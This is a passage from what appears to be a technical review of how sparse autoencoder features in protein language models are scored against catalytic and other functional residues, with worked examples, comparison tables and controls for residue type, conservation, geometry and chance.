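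### How a triad feature would score

Counting recall per domain solves a problem with long labels, but the catalytic triad is three single residues, so the score depends on whether each residue counts as a separate instance or all three count as one site. The table shows both results for four hypothetical features, tested on proteases with one triad each. The last feature marks all five residues of G-D-S-G-G, of which only the serine is catalytic.

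| Residues marked | Precision | Recall, counted separately | F1, counted separately | Recall, one site | F1, one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serine | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Serine and histidine | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G-D-S-G-G | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |

If the residues of a catalytic triad count separately, a feature that marks every catalytic serine and nothing else has an F1 of exactly 0.5, so it isn't a match, which requires an F1 above 0.5. If the residues count as one site, the same feature has an F1 of 1, and a reader could easily mistake it for a feature that represents the whole triad.

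In their preprint, Simon and Zou do not specify which method applies to active sites. They write that they preserved the grouping of annotations that cover several residues, but Swiss-Prot annotates each catalytic residue separately, including serine 200 of human trypsin-1. Trypsin's three catalytic residues therefore probably count separately.

UniProt describes each member of the triad in a serine protease as part of a "charge relay system", a phrase that is not in the preprint's list of matched concepts. The list includes three other types of active site, each named after an intermediate that the residue forms during the reaction: an acyl ester, a phosphohistidine and a tyrosine linked to DNA. A protein usually has only one residue with such a label, so a feature that marks a single residue can cover the whole site.

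The absence of the charge relay system is therefore weak evidence that the model has no feature for catalytic serines. A feature that marked every catalytic serine and nothing else would just miss the cut-off, and one limited to trypsins would score lower. If trypsins were half of the labelled proteases, its recall would be 1/6 and its F1 0.29. If Simon and Zou tested the label, its absence does indicate that no single feature marked most of the triad residues across these proteases with good precision. They probably did test it, because the domains of the trypsin and subtilisin families were both common enough to test.

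Both of those domains are on the list, and each also matched at least one neuron. Individual units of even the smallest ESM-2 apparently recognise serine proteases easily, but no reported unit passed the harder test of marking their catalytic residues.

### What the named features mark

One of the matched features, f/436, is useful for finding serine proteases, but it is no evidence of a feature for their catalytic residues. It revealed the missing peptidase S1 label that Simon and Zou confirmed with InterPro. It activates over a span of about 80 residues, and Simon and Zou describe its targets as water-repelling residues near disulfide bonds. In human trypsin-1, the catalytic histidine and serine are 137 positions apart, so no continuous span of 80 residues can contain the whole triad. Such a span could contain the histidine and the aspartate, at positions 63 and 107, but then at most 2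 of its 80 residues would be catalytic, and the feature's precision as a detector of the triad would be at most 0.025.

The domain-based score cannot show this difference. A feature that marks only catalytic serines and one that marks only the residues around a disulfide bond could both have an F1 of 1 for the peptidase S1 domain.

Another feature, f/939, activates at a much more precise position, a single conserved residue in the Nudix box. This box is a short motif in a family of enzymes that break down nucleotide-like molecules. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature lacked a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and the sequence around its marked residue closely resembled the labelled motifs. The match establishes only that the residue belongs to a Nudix box. The feature's description suggests that the residue also binds metal, and f/939 would be a good candidate for testing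 this because it marks the same position across proteins.

The evidence is thinner for a third group of proteins, bacterial enzymes that transfer sugars. Simon and Zou used a feature's activation and the annotated sites of one relative to propose binding sites for a sugar-carrying nucleotide and for magnesium in proteins without such labels. The relative's labelled residues lie next to those the feature activates on. No database confirmed the proposed sites, and Simon and Zou say they need further validation. InterPro can establish that a protein contains an unlabelled domain, but a proposed binding site has to be correct to the residue.

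### Descriptions written by language models

Most features match no Swiss-Prot concept, so Simon and Zou also had a general-purpose language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe what activates them. For each of 1,200 sampled features, they gave Claude a table listing proteins with a range of activation levels, the positions and amino acids where activation was highest, and Swiss-Prot's information about each protein. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's highest activation in each protein of a separate set. The median correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.72.

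This test checks whether a description identifies the right proteins, but not whether it identifies the right residues. If a feature marked a disulfide-bonded cysteine in every trypsin but was described as marking the catalytic serine, Claude would still accurately predict high activation in trypsins and low activation elsewhere. Claude was also given the test proteins' names, families and functions, so it could have recognised the trypsins without studying their sequences.

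Vague descriptions can score well for the same reason. One feature responds to water-repelling residues in enzymes that transfer acetyl groups, and Claude wrote that the feature was likely detecting "a key structural or functional motif involved in substrate binding or catalysis". That description would fit almost any conserved residue in an enzyme, yet its correlation was 0.83.

Simon and Zou found that the accuracy of a feature's description correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. They take this as a sign that the descriptions also work for features outside Swiss-Prot's categories. The weak correlation may also reflect a difference between the two tests, since only F1 penalises a feature for marking the wrong residues.

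*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dictionary trained on ESMC, a protein language model with 6 billion parameters. The dictionary has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active at each residue. GPT-5 agents wrote a description of every feature and classed 1,189 features (7%) as related to catalysis. The description of feature F10236 refers to the "catalytic triad geometry" and nucleophile elbow of alpha/beta hydrolases. This is the most explicit claim, in any of the dictionaries discussed here, that a feature represents a catalytic triad.

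Hu and colleagues support the description by showing that F10236 is the most informative feature about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase, one of a broad class of enzymes that use water to break bonds. But the mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, was only 0.025. In their set of 4,868 microbial enzymes, 1,100 of which were hydrolases, that is less than 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. A low value is understandable, because many hydrolases have neither the alpha/beta fold nor a triad, but it leaves the description largely unconfirmed.

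Together, the features carry information about enzyme function. A simple classifier that used only which features were most active in each protein put 78.9% of test enzymes into the correct one of 161 classes. BLASTp, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, achieved 80.5% but found no match for about an eighth of the proteins. Both the classifier and the mutual information use one summary per protein, so neither can show which residues F10236 activates on. It might respond to the geometry of the triad, or just to the small residues around the serine at the nucleophile elbow. Comparing its activations with the catalytic residues in M-CSA would test this directly.

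### Coverage in larger models

The smallest ESM-2 may be too small to have features for many functional sites. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) applied Simon and Zou's scoring to autoencoders trained on the 8-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 20,480 features, with about 100 active per residue. The table shows how many of 476 concepts had a feature with an F1 above 0.5. These results are for Matryoshka autoencoders, which must reconstruct the embedding both from the whole dictionary and from its first part alone.

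| Kind of concept | Concepts tested | Matched, 8 million parameters | Matched, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 50 (20%) | 193 (75%) |
| Regions | 55 | 10 (18%) | 19 (35%) |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 (13%) | 5 (33%) |
| Motifs | 37 | 2 (5%) | 6 (16%) |
| All | 476 | 72 (15%) | 233 (49%) |

A more conventional autoencoder, which keeps only the largest activations, also matched 233 concepts in the larger model. In the smaller model it matched 95, slightly more than the other autoencoder. The number of matches depended more on the size of the language model than on the type of autoencoder.

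Most of the improvement is in domains, the labels for which recall is easiest to obtain. The 233 matched concepts are the 223 domains, regions, zinc fingers and motifs in the first four rows, 5 kinds of targeting peptide, and 5 that Parsan and colleagues group as "other features". These six groups contain 378 of the 476 concepts, so the remaining 98 had no match. Any matched active sites must be among the "other features", so at most five types of active site were matched. A larger model therefore has many more features that respond to particular domains, but these results do not show a similar gain for catalytic residues.

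Totals from different studies are harder to compare. Simon and Zou matched 143 concepts in the same small model where Parsan and colleagues matched 72 or 95, but the two teams used different dictionaries and concept lists. Parsan and colleagues also caution that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features if they start from different random values. Another training run might split a feature such as f/436 into several or not learn it.

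A more recent study, *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026), reports active sites separately. Lu and colleagues trained a general-purpose chat model to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about proteins. The model receives its input from ESMC and stores a set of vectors for each residue, which it uses when it answers. The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on these vectors, both before and after the model learned to predict functions from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. They also trained one on the ESMC input. The table shows how many concepts had a dedicated feature.

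| Autoencoder trained on | Active sites (69) | Binding sites (141) | Domains, repeats and motifs (179) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC input | 7 | 17 | 37 |
| RumiFold, before function training | 13 | 32 | 50 |
| RumiFold, after function training | 19 | 35 | 64 |

Even in the best case, nearly three-quarters of active-site concepts have no dedicated feature. The number that do rises from 7 to 13 of 69 (19%) before the model trains on Gene Ontology terms. This suggests that learning to fold proteins, together with the other early training, separates functional sites more clearly.

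Lu and colleagues labelled a feature only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. By this rule, 13.7% of the final model's features received a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained dictionary. The untrained dictionary takes arbitrary directions in the vectors of a trained language model, so the 1.1% is an estimate of how often such a direction matches something in biology by chance. Training the autoencoder raised that rate about twelvefold. Simon and Zou used a different control, training autoencoders on a scrambled language model.

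The kind of labelled feature matters more than the number. According to Lu and colleagues, most labelled features detect a family or domain and activate on a few residues of each member. Only about one in a hundred is specific to a kind of residue. The best of these include a feature for histidines that bind ubiquinone, with an F1 of 0.96, and one for cysteines in disulfide bonds, with an F1 of 0.75. With ESMC as the input, 21.3% of features were labelled, a higher share than with RumiFold, but fewer were for active sites because most of the labelled features were family detectors.

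A model can contain the information even when coverage is low, since Liu and colleagues' probe recovered active sites well from ESM-2's embeddings. Gaps in Swiss-Prot also probably make some of RumiFold's features look worse than they are. But showing that a model has one unit for a catalytic site requires finding a feature that matches the site, and these studies have not found one for most kinds of active site.

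### Autoencoders trained on annotations

Like the autoencoders discussed so far, those in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) were trained without biological labels. When one of their features matches an annotation, the match is informative because the autoencoder was not trained to produce it.

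Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) give up this advantage in *ProtSAE* to obtain cleaner features, arguing that ordinary features often mix several biological meanings. They reserve one feature for each concept in a chosen list and train a linear probe alongside it to predict the concept's annotation from the embedding. The training loss penalises wrong annotation predictions, errors in rebuilding the embedding, and violations of known relations between concepts, such as one function being a subtype of another. Each reserved feature uses its probe's weights multiplied by a positive number learned in training, which changes the feature's strength but not its direction.

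A reserved feature is thus a linear probe built into the dictionary. If it matches its annotation, this shows that the annotation can be decoded from the embeddings, as a match from a separate probe would. It cannot show that the autoencoder discovered a unit for the concept, because training assigned the feature to that concept. Testing on new proteins doesn't change this. Liu, Lei and colleagues excluded the training proteins when they compared features with 15 Gene Ontology terms, which guards against memorising individual proteins, but the features for those terms had still been trained on the same kind of label.

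ProtSAE predicted protein function with an average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.797, compared with 0.565 for the best autoencoder trained without labels and 0.751 for a linear probe on the original embeddings. Liu, Lei and colleagues also tried a version in which the reconstruction error could change the reserved weights. It rebuilt the embeddings slightly better but predicted functions much worse. Training for reconstruction apparently moves these features away from the annotations, so their agreement with biology depends on the labels.

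The two approaches overlap slightly, because Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot labels to choose one of 20 finished dictionaries for each layer. This gave their features a small advantage on the same concepts. But this selection cannot create a feature that none of the dictionaries contains, whereas ProtSAE adjusts the weights of its reserved features at every training step to fit the labels.

Some of the information in ProtSAE does not come from its training labels. A Gene Ontology term applies to a whole protein and does not specify which residues are responsible, yet Liu, Lei and colleagues show that their sodium transport feature activates strongly on the membrane-crossing segments of one protein. Such agreement would be useful evidence if it were repeated over many proteins and scored against annotated sites. Their metal-binding features cannot be tested this way, because the training data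 already identified the binding residues.

ProtSAE also has features with no assigned concept, which are trained only to reconstruct the embedding. Researchers could withhold the charge relay label from training and then check whether any of these features marks the triad. This test would be independent of the training labels, as Simon and Zou's original test was, as long as no other label used in training identified the same residues.

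## Controls for residue type, conservation, geometry and chance

A feature can match catalytic residues without carrying any information about catalysis. Catalytic residues are mostly of a few amino acid types, tend to lie near the middle of the protein, and rarely change in evolution. A feature that tracked any of these properties would rank them highly, and when researchers search thousands of features, some will match by luck. To show that a feature carries information beyond a simpler property, researchers have to measure how much of its score that property can explain.

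### One catalytic serine among thirty

Suppose a protein of 250 residues has 30 serines, one of them catalytic, and a detector gives every serine a score of 1 and every other residue a score of 0. The catalytic serine outranks the 220 residues of other types and ties with the 29 other serines. Ties count as half, so

AUROC = (220 + 29 × ½) ÷ 249 = 0.94

Among the serines alone, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The table adds two detectors that also rank all serines above all other residues but give each serine a different score.

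| Detector | AUROC, all residues | AUROC, serines only |
|---|---|---|
| Scores all serines equally | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Ranks the catalytic serine 4th of 30 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Ranks the catalytic serine last of 30 | 0.88 | 0 |

The third detector gets every comparison between the catalytic serine and another serine wrong, but still scores 0.88 overall because 88% of the comparisons are with residues that are not serines. The second detector helps identify which serine is catalytic, but scores only 0.05 higher than the first.

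Liu and colleagues extended the serine-only comparison to every type of amino acid in their study of ESMFold. They call each combination of a protein p and a residue type r a cell, calculate the AUROC inside each cell, and average over the set of cells C:

within-type AUROC = (1 ÷ |C|) × Σ AUROC(p, r)

In human trypsin-1, the histidine, aspartate and serine cells each contain one triad residue. A feature active only on the catalytic serine would score 1 in the serine cell and 0.5 in the other two, for an average of 0.67.

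A cell needs at least one labelled and one unlabelled residue, so a protein whose only histidine is catalytic has no usable histidine cell. All cells also have equal weight, so a cell with only one comparison (two histidines, one of them catalytic) counts as much as a cell with 30 serines.

### Residue type and ESMFold's features

Liu and colleagues applied the control to features from ESMFold's folding trunk, the part of the network that turns ESM-2's embeddings into a structure. Each dictionary had 8,192 features, 16 of them active at any residue. For each kind of site, they picked the feature with the best raw AUROC on one part of the proteins and scored it on the rest, then swapped the two parts. They then repeated the search using within-type AUROC to pick the feature. The "type alone" column shows how well a detector can do using only the amino acid type at each position.

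| Label | Type alone | Picked by raw score: raw | Picked by raw score: within type | Picked by within-type score: raw | Picked by within-type score: within type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycosylation | 0.972 | 0.950 | 0.563 | 0.691 | 0.782 |
| Active site | 0.896 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.581 | 0.974 |
| Metal binding | 0.894 | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.605 | 0.924 |
| Modified residue | 0.845 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.802 |
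| Transmembrane segment | 0.720 | 0.744 | 0.777 | 0.572 | 0.771 |
| Signal peptide | 0.699 | 0.881 | 0.965 | 0.881 | 0.965 |
| Ligand binding | 0.673 | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.540 | 0.761 |

For the first four labels, the best of 8,192 features did worse than residue type alone, a baseline that needs only one number for each of the twenty amino acids. Residue type does so well on active sites because of the chemistry of catalysis. According to *Mechanism and Catalytic Site Atlas (M-CSA)*, a paper on the database of that name, water-repelling amino acids very rarely have a catalytic role, although alanine, leucine, glycine and valine are the four most common amino acids in the database's enzymes. A detector can therefore rule out much of a protein by residue type.

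The glycosylation feature picked by raw score is close to a pure asparagine detector. Its AUROC falls from 0.950 to 0.563 when only asparagines are compared. The active-site feature has a lower raw AUROC, 0.863, but it falls only to 0.846 when residues are compared with others of the same type. Its raw score is below the residue-type baseline even though it mostly detects something other than residue type. Comparing a feature's raw score with the baseline is therefore not enough to show what the feature responds to, and researchers also have to compare residues of the same type.

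The active-site result also holds on better labels. Liu and colleagues measured a within-type AUROC of 0.87 across all of M-CSA. At that level, two or three of trypsin's twenty or so serines would score higher than the catalytic one. This is well above chance but doesn't reliably identify the catalytic serine.

### High within type, low overall

The feature with the best within-type score for active sites reaches 0.974 within type but only 0.581 over all residues. The two scores are compatible because a feature can rank a catalytic serine above nearly all other serines but below many residues of other types.

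A feature could produce both scores if it ranked residues correctly within each type but poorly across types. In the protein with 30 serines, for example, the catalytic serine could outrank 97% of the other serines but only 53% of the other residues. A sparse feature is unlikely to behave like this. If 16 of 8,192 features are active at each residue, the average feature is zero on 99.8% of residues. A catalytic residue that activates such a feature outranks nearly all other residues, whether or not they are the same type, and one that doesn't activate it ties with nearly all of them, so the two scores would be both close to 1 or both close to 0.5.

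A more plausible explanation is that the two averages cover different proteins. Suppose the feature marks the catalytic residues perfectly in 16% of proteins and is silent in the rest. Its average raw AUROC is then

0.16 × 1 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.58

If the within-type average leaves out cells where the feature is inactive, it covers only proteins on which the feature activates and can be close to 1. This is a conjecture, because Liu and colleagues do not specify which cells they counted. It would also explain the other labels, since every feature in the table that changed under the new rule ended up with a raw score between 0.54 and 0.69.

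If the conjecture is right, the 0.974 belongs to a feature that finds active sites very precisely in about one protein in six. It might respond to one family of enzymes and would be a poor general detector of active sites, so anyone who quotes the 0.974 should also quote the 0.581.

Choosing a feature by its within-type score does not always find a better one. For transmembrane segments, the new feature had a slightly lower within-type score on the test proteins than the old one (0.771 against 0.777) and a much lower raw score. For signal peptides, both rules picked the same feature. A signal peptide is a stretch at the start of the protein rather than a kind of residue, so residue type had little influence on the choice.

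### When residue type is part of the mechanism

One objection to this control is that it removes real biology. Only cysteines can form disulfide bonds, and N-linked sugars attach only to asparagines. A model that has learned which amino acid each of these sites requires has learned a biological fact, but a within-type score excludes that knowledge. Liu and colleagues accept this point and use the within-type score to divide up a feature's performance rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

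The objection is fair, but it is weak when the claim is that a feature represents disulfide bonds. Even a network with shuffled weights has features for single amino acids, so a feature for cysteine is not evidence of learning. Identifying which cysteines are bonded is harder, and some of ESMFold's features carry that information. The best disulfide feature scores 0.956 over all residues, and one chosen under the control scores 0.908 among cysteines.

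The objection is even weaker for the catalytic triad, because trypsin's other serines have the same reactive group as serine 195 but do not cut proteins. A within-type comparison, such as serine 195 against the other serines, tests for this difference.

The appropriate score also depends on the purpose. For a biologist who wants a shortlist of possible glycosylation sites, it doesn't matter if the detector relies on asparagine. An interpretability researcher who names a feature "glycosylation site" claims that it detects more than asparagine, and needs the within-type score to support that claim.

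Comparing only residues of the same type does not rule out other simple explanations. A detector that matched the sequence GDSGG, or one that picked the most conserved serine, would rank trypsin's catalytic serine above all its other serines and get a perfect score on that comparison.

### Distance to the centre of the protein

Enzymes usually bind their substrates in a pocket, so catalytic residues tend to lie deeper in the protein than most residues do. Liu and colleagues found that a residue's distance from the centre of the protein alone detects catalytic residues in M-CSA with an AUROC of 0.82. Their feature reached 0.87, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because the 0.87 was calculated within residue types and the 0.82 apparently across all of them. Many of a protein's serines are on its surface, so distance to the centre could also separate catalytic serines from other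 serines. Scoring distance within residue types would show how much of the 0.87 it accounts for.

Biologists used this signal long before protein language models existed. In *How accurate and statistically robust are catalytic site predictions*, Chea and Livesay (2007) treated each of 283 unrelated protein structures as a network, linking any two residues within 8.5 Å of each other. They measured closeness centrality, which is high for residues that can reach all the others in few steps. The 844 catalytic residues averaged 0.19 and the 96,280 other residues averaged 0.16. The difference was clear, but the two groups' values overlapped substantially.

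The most central residues are seldom catalytic, because a protein's core consists mainly of water-repelling residues packed together. When Chea and Livesay picked the five or six most central residues in each protein, only 6.3% of the picks were catalytic. When they excluded amino acids whose chemistry makes them unlikely catalysts and picked again, the share rose to 16.5%. The picks then included at least one catalytic residue in 56% of the proteins, up from 28%. Random picks would have included one in about 5% of the proteins.

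Residue type and position in the fold together thus predict active sites much better than position alone. A feature that combined them could look like a detector of active sites, even though it could not distinguish a catalytic histidine from another histidine at the same depth.

### Conservation

Conservation is an even stronger rival explanation. The review *Enzyme function and evolution through the lens of bioinformatics* describes catalytic residues as extremely well conserved, in some cases more so than the overall fold. When one of them changes, catalytic function nearly always changes or is lost too.

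Fajardo and Fiser (2013), in *Protein structure based prediction of catalytic residues*, compared several properties and found that conservation was the most informative. They measured it by relative entropy:

conservation = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the frequency of an amino acid at one position among related proteins, q is its frequency in proteins generally, and the sum runs over the twenty amino acids. Discarding residues that scored below 3.5 removed 80% of the non-catalytic residues in their training structures but only 13% of the catalytic ones.

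This measure includes some information about residue type. If every relative has the same amino acid at a position, the score is log(1 ÷ q), so a fully conserved histidine scores higher than a fully conserved leucine because histidine is rarer. The baselines therefore overlap, so subtracting one score from another would not separate their contributions.

Fajardo and Fiser then trained a small neural network on the conserved residues, giving it only each residue's amino acid type and distance from the protein's centre of mass. In 29 test structures with 9,262 residues, 111 of them catalytic, the network selected 411 residues, including 70 of the catalytic ones. This gives a precision of 0.17, a recall of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.27. The best attention score in Buton and colleagues' comparison had an F1 of 0.23 on a different set of enzymes. The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, but they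 give a rough idea of how well conservation, amino acid type and distance from the centre of mass can identify catalytic residues without a language model.

Liu and colleagues compared their features with conservation on 139 proteins linked to brain diseases. The table gives the AUROC for sites in proteins whose structures ESMFold predicts with confidence. The last row is for features from InterPLM's published dictionary.

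| Detector | Active site | Metal binding | Ligand binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.826 |
| ESMFold trunk features | 0.899 | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| Distance to the centre | 0.825 | 0.802 | 0.775 |
| InterPLM features | 0.650 | 0.543 | 0.574 |

Conservation beat the trunk's features on all three kinds of site, so Liu and colleagues understate the result by calling conservation "competitive throughout". For metal and ligand binding, the trunk's features were also barely better than distance to the centre. The trunk's features have their clearest advantage over the InterPLM features, the weakest detector in the table.

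Liu and colleagues also applied the detector to structures that AlphaFold had predicted from single sequences, without the related sequences it normally uses. The detector's within-type score fell from 0.87 to between 0.51 and 0.62. They conclude that the trunk's catalytic signal comes from evolutionary information in ESM-2's embeddings rather than from geometry that the trunk computes.

Controlling for conservation is fair, even though a model can learn about catalysis only from its traces in sequences, because conservation has many causes. *Networks of High Mutual Information Define the Structural Proximity of Catalytic Sites*, a study of 434 protein families, points out that many non-catalytic residues are highly conserved and that some catalytic residues are not conserved throughout their family. In trypsin, the cysteines of disulfide bonds and the glycines around the catalytic serine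 are conserved for reasons other than catalysis. A feature for catalysis should distinguish the catalytic residues from these other conserved residues, which a feature for conservation would also mark.

The total scores in the table cannot show whether the trunk's features do this. Researchers could find out by comparing each catalytic residue only with equally conserved residues in the same protein, just as the within-type score compares residues of the same type. They could also train a classifier on residue type, conservation and distance to the centre, and test whether adding the feature improves its predictions. The second approach makes better use of the data, because few proteins have many serines that are equally conserved.

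Neither approach would cleanly separate conservation from geometry. *Functional Sites Induce Long-Range Evolutionary Constraints in Enzymes* reports that residues closer to the active site evolve more slowly, and that this gradient extends through most of the structure. The gradient is strong enough to help locate active sites. In 18% of the enzymes, the point that best explained the pattern of evolutionary rates was a catalytic residue, and in another 37% it was within 7.5 Å of one. Controlling for distance therefore also removes some of the effect of conservation.

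### High rankings with little overlap

AUROC can also hide how poorly a feature's strongest activations line up with the labelled residues. Liu and colleagues checked this directly, by measuring the overlap between the residues where a feature is most active and the residues that carry the label:

overlap = residues in both sets ÷ residues in either set

The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. The last column of the table gives the share of proteins in which the overlap was greater than expected from randomly placed residues.

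| Label | AUROC | Overlap | Proteins above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disulfide bond | 0.98 | 0.79 | 91% |
| Glycosylation | 0.95 | 0.13 | 52% |
| Active site | 0.80 | 0.03 | 9% |
| Signal peptide | 0.79 | 0.35 | 73% |
| Transmembrane segment | 0.77 | 0.46 | 68% |
| Metal binding | 0.76 | 0.48 | 76% |
| Ligand binding | 0.74 | 0.11 | 38% |

The active-site feature has a higher AUROC than the metal-binding feature but only about a sixteenth of the overlap. For example, suppose a protein of 250 residues has three catalytic residues, and a feature ranks them 20th, 50th and 83rd. On average, 49 of the 247 non-catalytic residues rank above each catalytic one, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. If the feature's 30 most active residues are treated as its predictions, only one of them is catalytic. The predicted and catalytic sets together contain 32 residues and share one, an overlap of 0.03. Saito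 and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn more generally that ROC plots are easy to misread when positives are rare.

Liu and colleagues explain that the active-site feature responds to the whole pocket, not to the one to three labelled residues. The same feature was their best detector of ligand-binding residues, which supports this explanation. It is a reasonable candidate for a "functional pocket" feature, but calling it a catalytic-residue feature would be wrong. The 9% in the last column is another reason for caution, because about 5% of proteins would have passed by chance if the test used the customary 5% threshold.

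### Permutation tests

The last column of that table comes from a permutation test, which estimates how well a detector would score if its activations had nothing to do with the biology. Setlur and colleagues used permutation tests on a larger scale, in a study of the smallest ESM-2. They turned the usual comparison round and asked whether the shape of a protein could predict where a feature is active. For each of 10,240 features in a layer, they proceeded as follows:

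1. Take up to 500 of the proteins that activate the feature most strongly, and count a residue as active if its activation is in the top fifth of the feature's non-zero values.
2. Describe every residue by 44 numbers. Most measure how the chain bends, twists and packs around the residue in AlphaFold's predicted structure, and five record the mix of amino acids nearby.
3. Train a classifier, made of 80 small decision trees, to predict the active residues from these numbers, and measure its PR-AUC.
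4. Shuffle the active labels among the residues of each protein, which keeps their number the same but breaks any link with geometry. Measure the PR-AUC again, and repeat 100 times.

The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels. Researchers commonly count the real result as one more shuffle, so with 100 shuffles, a feature that scores higher on the real labels than on any shuffle has a p-value of 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01.

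Testing 10,240 features creates a further problem. Even if none of them had any connection with geometry, about 512 would have a p-value below 0.05. Setlur and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the features that pass. *Bon-EV*, a paper on a related correction, sets out the rule. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank k at which

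p(k) ≤ (k ÷ m) × 0.05

and accept the first k results. The rule keeps the expected share of false findings at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively correlated. It doesn't identify which findings are false. *Mining Genome-Wide Genetic Markers* gives a simple illustration: among 100 accepted results at a rate of 0.1, about 10 should be false.

At layer 2, 84.38% of the features passed, or about 8,640, so up to about 430 may be false positives. The correction becomes less strict as more features pass. At this layer, the largest p-value that could pass was 0.05 × 0.84, or about 0.042, so a feature could pass even if three of its 100 shuffles matched the real result.

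Shuffling residues one by one may also make the test too easy to pass. Features are often active over a run of neighbouring residues, and backbone shape changes gradually along the chain, so the two can coincide over a long stretch by chance. Shuffling breaks up the runs and makes such long coincidences very rare. *A Probabilistic Framework for Decoding Behavior From in vivo Calcium Imaging Data*, on recordings of brain activity, warns that complete randomisation inflates significance, and recommends shifting the whole recording in time. *Uncovering Networks from Genome-Wide Association Studies via Circular Genomic Permutation* applies the same kind of shift to positions along the genome.

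A similar test for proteins would shift a feature's activations along the chain, wrapping any that pass the end back to the start. A run of activations at residues 101 to 110 might move to 141 to 150 and would stay unbroken. Setlur and colleagues' features would probably pass this test less often, but how much less often is unknown without running it.

The main test kept the trained classifier and shuffled only the labels, so training raised the real score but not the shuffled scores. Retraining the classifier for every shuffle at layer 4 reduced the number of significant features by only about 0.3%.

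Permutation tests account for only one source of chance matches. Lu and colleagues compared 16,384 features with 562 residue-level and 8,714 protein-level concepts, or about 152 million pairs, so some good matches were bound to occur by chance. Shuffling the labels for one feature at a time cannot measure the effect of searching so many pairs, but a control such as their untrained dictionary can.

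### Significant associations and strong ones

Setlur and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four simpler explanations. They used MEME, a standard program, to find short sequence motifs that recur around a feature's strongest activations. For position, they tried 22 rules such as "among the first 20 residues" or "in the middle fifth of the chain". They also tested InterPro's annotations, both as labels for whole proteins and for stretches of residues. The table shows the percentage of features with a significant association.

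| Explanation | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterPro, whole protein | 56.1 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| InterPro, residues | 42.0 | 61.5 | 67.7 |
| Position in the chain | 62.2 | 79.2 | 71.4 |
| Sequence motif | 69.3 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Local geometry | 84.4 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Any of these | 86.5 | 93.5 | 94.6 |

Geometry covers the most features, but most features have several significant explanations. At layer 4, at least 78% of features are associated with both geometry and position, because the shares for the two (79.2% and 92.8%) add up to far more than the 93.5% of features that have any association. A feature for G-D-S-G-G would probably be significantly associated with both motif and geometry, because the loop around the catalytic serine has much the same shape in all trypsins.

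The percentages are not a fair ranking of the explanations either. The geometry and motif tests use PR-AUC, which is about 0.01 by chance for these features, so even a weak association scores well above chance. The whole-protein test uses F1, whose typical chance score of about 0.5 is much harder to beat.

Significance is also a poor measure of how well geometry predicts a feature. The next table groups the features with a significant geometric association by their PR-AUC on 10,000 proteins that Setlur and colleagues held out from training.

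| PR-AUC | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 95.2% | 81.7% | 91.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.3% | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| Above 0.6 | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.6% |

For most features, geometry predicts activity better than chance but not well. At layer 4, about 575 of the 10,240 features have a PR-AUC above 0.6 and can fairly be described as detecting a local shape. Setlur and colleagues recognise this difference and concentrate on features above 0.3. Chea and Livesay's results also combine high statistical significance with poor prediction. Picking the most central residues gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁶ although 94% of the picks were wrong, because with nearly 100,000 residues even a weak tendency is highly significant.

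A strong geometric match can add detail to a database label. Four features at layer 4 share the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", so the label alone cannot distinguish them. In one example protein they are active on different parts of the domain, and the classifier predicts each of them with a PR-AUC above 0.65.

Five of the geometric classifier's 44 inputs describe amino-acid composition, so it is not purely geometric. Setlur and colleagues report that the features with a PR-AUC above 0.3 at layer 4 depend mainly on backbone shape. They do not report this for the weaker associations, which are the large majority. Training the classifier on the five composition inputs alone would give a residue-type baseline for every feature.

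Using AlphaFold's predicted structures appears to be a smaller problem. Setlur and colleagues repeated the measurement on experimental structures for seven proteins, and the PR-AUC never changed by more than about 0.03. The sample is small, but the scores ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so the agreement was not limited to easy cases.

For catalytic residues, a more basic limit is that the geometric inputs trace only the backbone, with one carbon atom per residue. Replacing serine 195 of trypsin with alanine would destroy nearly all of the enzyme's activity, but if the fold stayed the same, the shape measurements would be unchanged and only the composition inputs would shift slightly.

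## Family resemblance or catalytic chemistry

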